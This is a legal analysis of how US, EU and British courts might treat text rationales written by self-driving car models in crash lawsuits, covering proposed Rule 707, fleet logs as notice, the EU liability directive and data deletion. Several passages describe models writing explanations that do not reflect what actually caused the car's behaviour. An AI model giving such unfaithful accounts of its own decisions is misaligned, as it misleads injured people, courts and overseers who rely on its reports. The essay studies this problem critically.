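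Rule 707 remains a proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The note attached to the revised draft is still useful because a judge could ask the questions in it under Rule 702. The table gives answers for a rationale from an Alpamayo-type model.

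| What the judge would consider | Likely answer for a rationale |
|---|---|
| Does the training data fit the case? | Partly. Annotators wrote or checked some of the example texts, but mostly for uneventful driving. |
| Did anyone validate the system in similar circumstances? | Not in real crashes. |
| What records exist, and can others reproduce the output? | Only if the maker kept the model, the inputs and the seeds. |
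| Have independent evaluators had access? | Yes for the public models, but not for the student models that carmakers will use. |
| Does the other side know how and why the system works? | It knows the general design, but not what caused a particular path. |

The draft note adds that a court should usually find an AI process unreliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result, unless validation shows a low error rate. A maker couldn't supply that explanation by pointing to the rationale, because the judge would need to know how the model produces accurate rationales, and the rationale doesn't show that.

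Rule 707 might not apply to rationales, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A human driver who testifies "I slowed for the pedestrian" is an ordinary witness, so a lawyer could argue that the same statement from a car isn't expert testimony either. The stronger argument is that it is, because a driver testifies from experience, while explaining what caused a neural network's output takes technical knowledge. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

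### What the maker could have known

An injured person might not need to prove that any rationale was faithful. Suppose a fleet's logs contain 4,000 cases in six months where the text called for slowing for a pedestrian but the planned path kept the car at the same speed. The injured person's lawyers could argue that the maker should have investigated the mismatch long before the crash. They would be using the texts to show that the maker had warning of a problem, not to prove that the texts were true, so the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude the texts even if Bellin's proposal became law.

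Some texts may have mentioned pedestrians who weren't there, and an automatic monitor would have raised some false alarms, so the lawyers could have an expert check the video for a random 200 of the 4,000. If the car should have slowed in 150 of them, the total number in which it should have slowed is probably between about 2,760 and 3,240.

The maker could reply that its cars had met 20 million pedestrians in that period, or that few of the cases resembled the crash. US courts usually require other incidents to be substantially similar to the one at issue, though they often relax this when the incidents are used only to show that the maker had been warned. The maker might also never have received the logs. The lawyers would then have to argue that a careful company would have collected them.

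A judge who admitted the logs for this purpose could tell jurors not to treat any particular sentence as proof of why the car moved. Jurors would struggle to follow that instruction if the sentence was "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead" and the car had hit a pedestrian.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The maker's knowledge matters less under the EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, because an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones.

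Once an injured person has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Makers might offer rationales to meet that requirement, since sentences are far easier to read than model weights. A court should be wary of accepting rationales in place of replay data, because a rationale may not give the real cause of what the car did.

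If a maker fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that each presumed point is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

A maker might use a rationale to argue against the second presumption, claiming that proof isn't excessively difficult because the log contains the reason. In the invented crash this argument should fail, because the text doesn't explain why the car kept its speed. With a rationale that fitted the crash better, the maker could persuade a court to withhold the presumption, even if the rationale was unfaithful. The injured person would then need the replay data to show that proof was still difficult.

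### The British presumption about computers

Under the common law, English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 1999, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament removed that requirement.

The Post Office scandal showed the danger of presuming that computers work correctly. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters after faulty accounting software called Horizon reported shortfalls at their branches, and the sub-postmasters had no practical way to prove the software wrong. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, but only for criminal cases, so such a reform wouldn't directly help someone suing over a crash.

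A court shouldn't treat the presumption that a computer worked properly as evidence that a rationale is true. Horizon was malfunctioning when it produced false figures, but a driving model can work exactly as its developers built it and still write an unfaithful sentence, because its training rewarded text that looked right. The presumption would establish at most that the model wrote the sentence.

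*AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) works through an invented British case. A car driving itself in the rain hits a bollard about 10 metres before some roadworks, without warning its user, who is reading a book. The insurer blames the user for 80% of the accident, on the grounds that the car wasn't designed for roadworks.

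British law makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, which is supposed to spare people a lawsuit, but here the user has to sue anyway. Recorder data should settle whether the car was driving itself and whether it gave a warning, but not whether it detected the bollard or the muddy roadworks signs. For that, the user would need video and data on the system's decisions, which the manufacturer isn't obliged to store. The manufacturer could answer that another company controls the data, that producing it would cost too much, or that it no longer exists.

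The manufacturer might produce an explanation that rain delayed detection of the roadworks. Pattinson and colleagues warn that the court is more likely to accept it if the user can't afford an expert to challenge it. They add that only the manufacturer's staff may understand the system well enough to do so.

Pattinson and colleagues compare explanations generated after the event to hearsay, because these estimate what the system did instead of recording it. In English civil courts, the comparison affects how much weight an explanation gets more than whether it is admitted, since those courts don't exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay. The comparison fits a separate explainer better than Alpamayo, which writes its text before it plans the path. Pattinson and colleagues trust explanations built into a model more, and describe them as accurately reflecting the decision. The experiments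 on driving models don't support that description for rationales.

As a remedy, they suggest presuming that an automated car is responsible for any crash it is involved in unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The manufacturer already has the data, so the presumption would give it a reason to keep records that could clear it. But the manufacturer would sometimes pay for crashes that its car didn't cause.

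### What lawyers want from an explanation

In *What to Explain and How?*, Xu, Zhan and Taylor (2024) looked at how language models might write explanations for lawyers in self-driving car cases. They found no earlier work on exactly this question. They reviewed 31 papers, 15 of them on what lawyers need, but did not survey lawyers. According to the papers, explanations should be accurate, relevant to the legal issue, faithful to the system's reasoning and free of bias.

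Lawyers for an injured person also need to know when the system tends to malfunction, what design flaws it has, and whether its failures are already documented. A single rationale contains none of this, so a searchable log from a whole fleet would be more useful, particularly for finding earlier failures like the one in the case.

Xu and colleagues also point out that language models can make things up, so lawyers would have to keep checking the explanations. A rationale could still help a lawyer with a small budget decide which replay to pay for first.

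### Keep, delete or never write

A maker's lawyers might reasonably see rationales as a liability, because jurors can easily understand them and a log full of mismatches could show that the company had ignored a warning. But engineers want the logs for debugging, and a rationale backed by good tests could help clear the software. Which consideration matters more depends largely on how the law treats missing data.

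A US company can usually delete routine data on a schedule. Once it should expect a lawsuit, it has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it fails and the data can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge remedy the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to assume the lost data was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Overwriting a system's rationales every minute would rarely show such intent, unless the company failed to stop it after learning of a crash.

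Withholding data that exists is riskier. Benavides v. Tesla concerned a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. The car sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data, but an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. In 2025 a jury found the company partly liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million, though the missing data was only one part of the case.

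The EU directive makes it riskier for a maker to refuse to disclose evidence, because refusal can lead to a presumption that the product was defective. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence the maker still has, so deleting records early might avoid that presumption. The injured person could then argue that the missing records made the case excessively difficult to prove. A maker that deletes everything also risks having no evidence for its own defence, since people can generally sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market.

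The safest choice for a cautious legal department may be never to generate rationales in the car. No rule requires them, and nobody can accuse a company of destroying text it never generated. NVIDIA's plan to put smaller student models in cars could also eliminate in-car rationales, even without a legal motive.

A company might also be able to keep the results of its own replays private if it ran them at its lawyers' request, because US law gives some protection to material prepared for litigation. The original logs wouldn't qualify, because the car made them during ordinary driving. If the company withheld its results, an injured person would need the model and its inputs, as well as the log, to repeat the tests.

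Lawmakers could protect rationales from use in damages suits, much as US law limits access to cockpit recordings, so that makers would have less reason to avoid creating them. But this would also keep evidence of ignored warnings from the people those warnings concerned. Requiring makers to preserve the model, inputs and random seeds after every serious crash would work better. Investigators and courts could then test what had made the car act, even if the model couldn't write rationales. If it could, anyone with access could regenerate a deleted rationale, so the maker would gain very little by deleting it.
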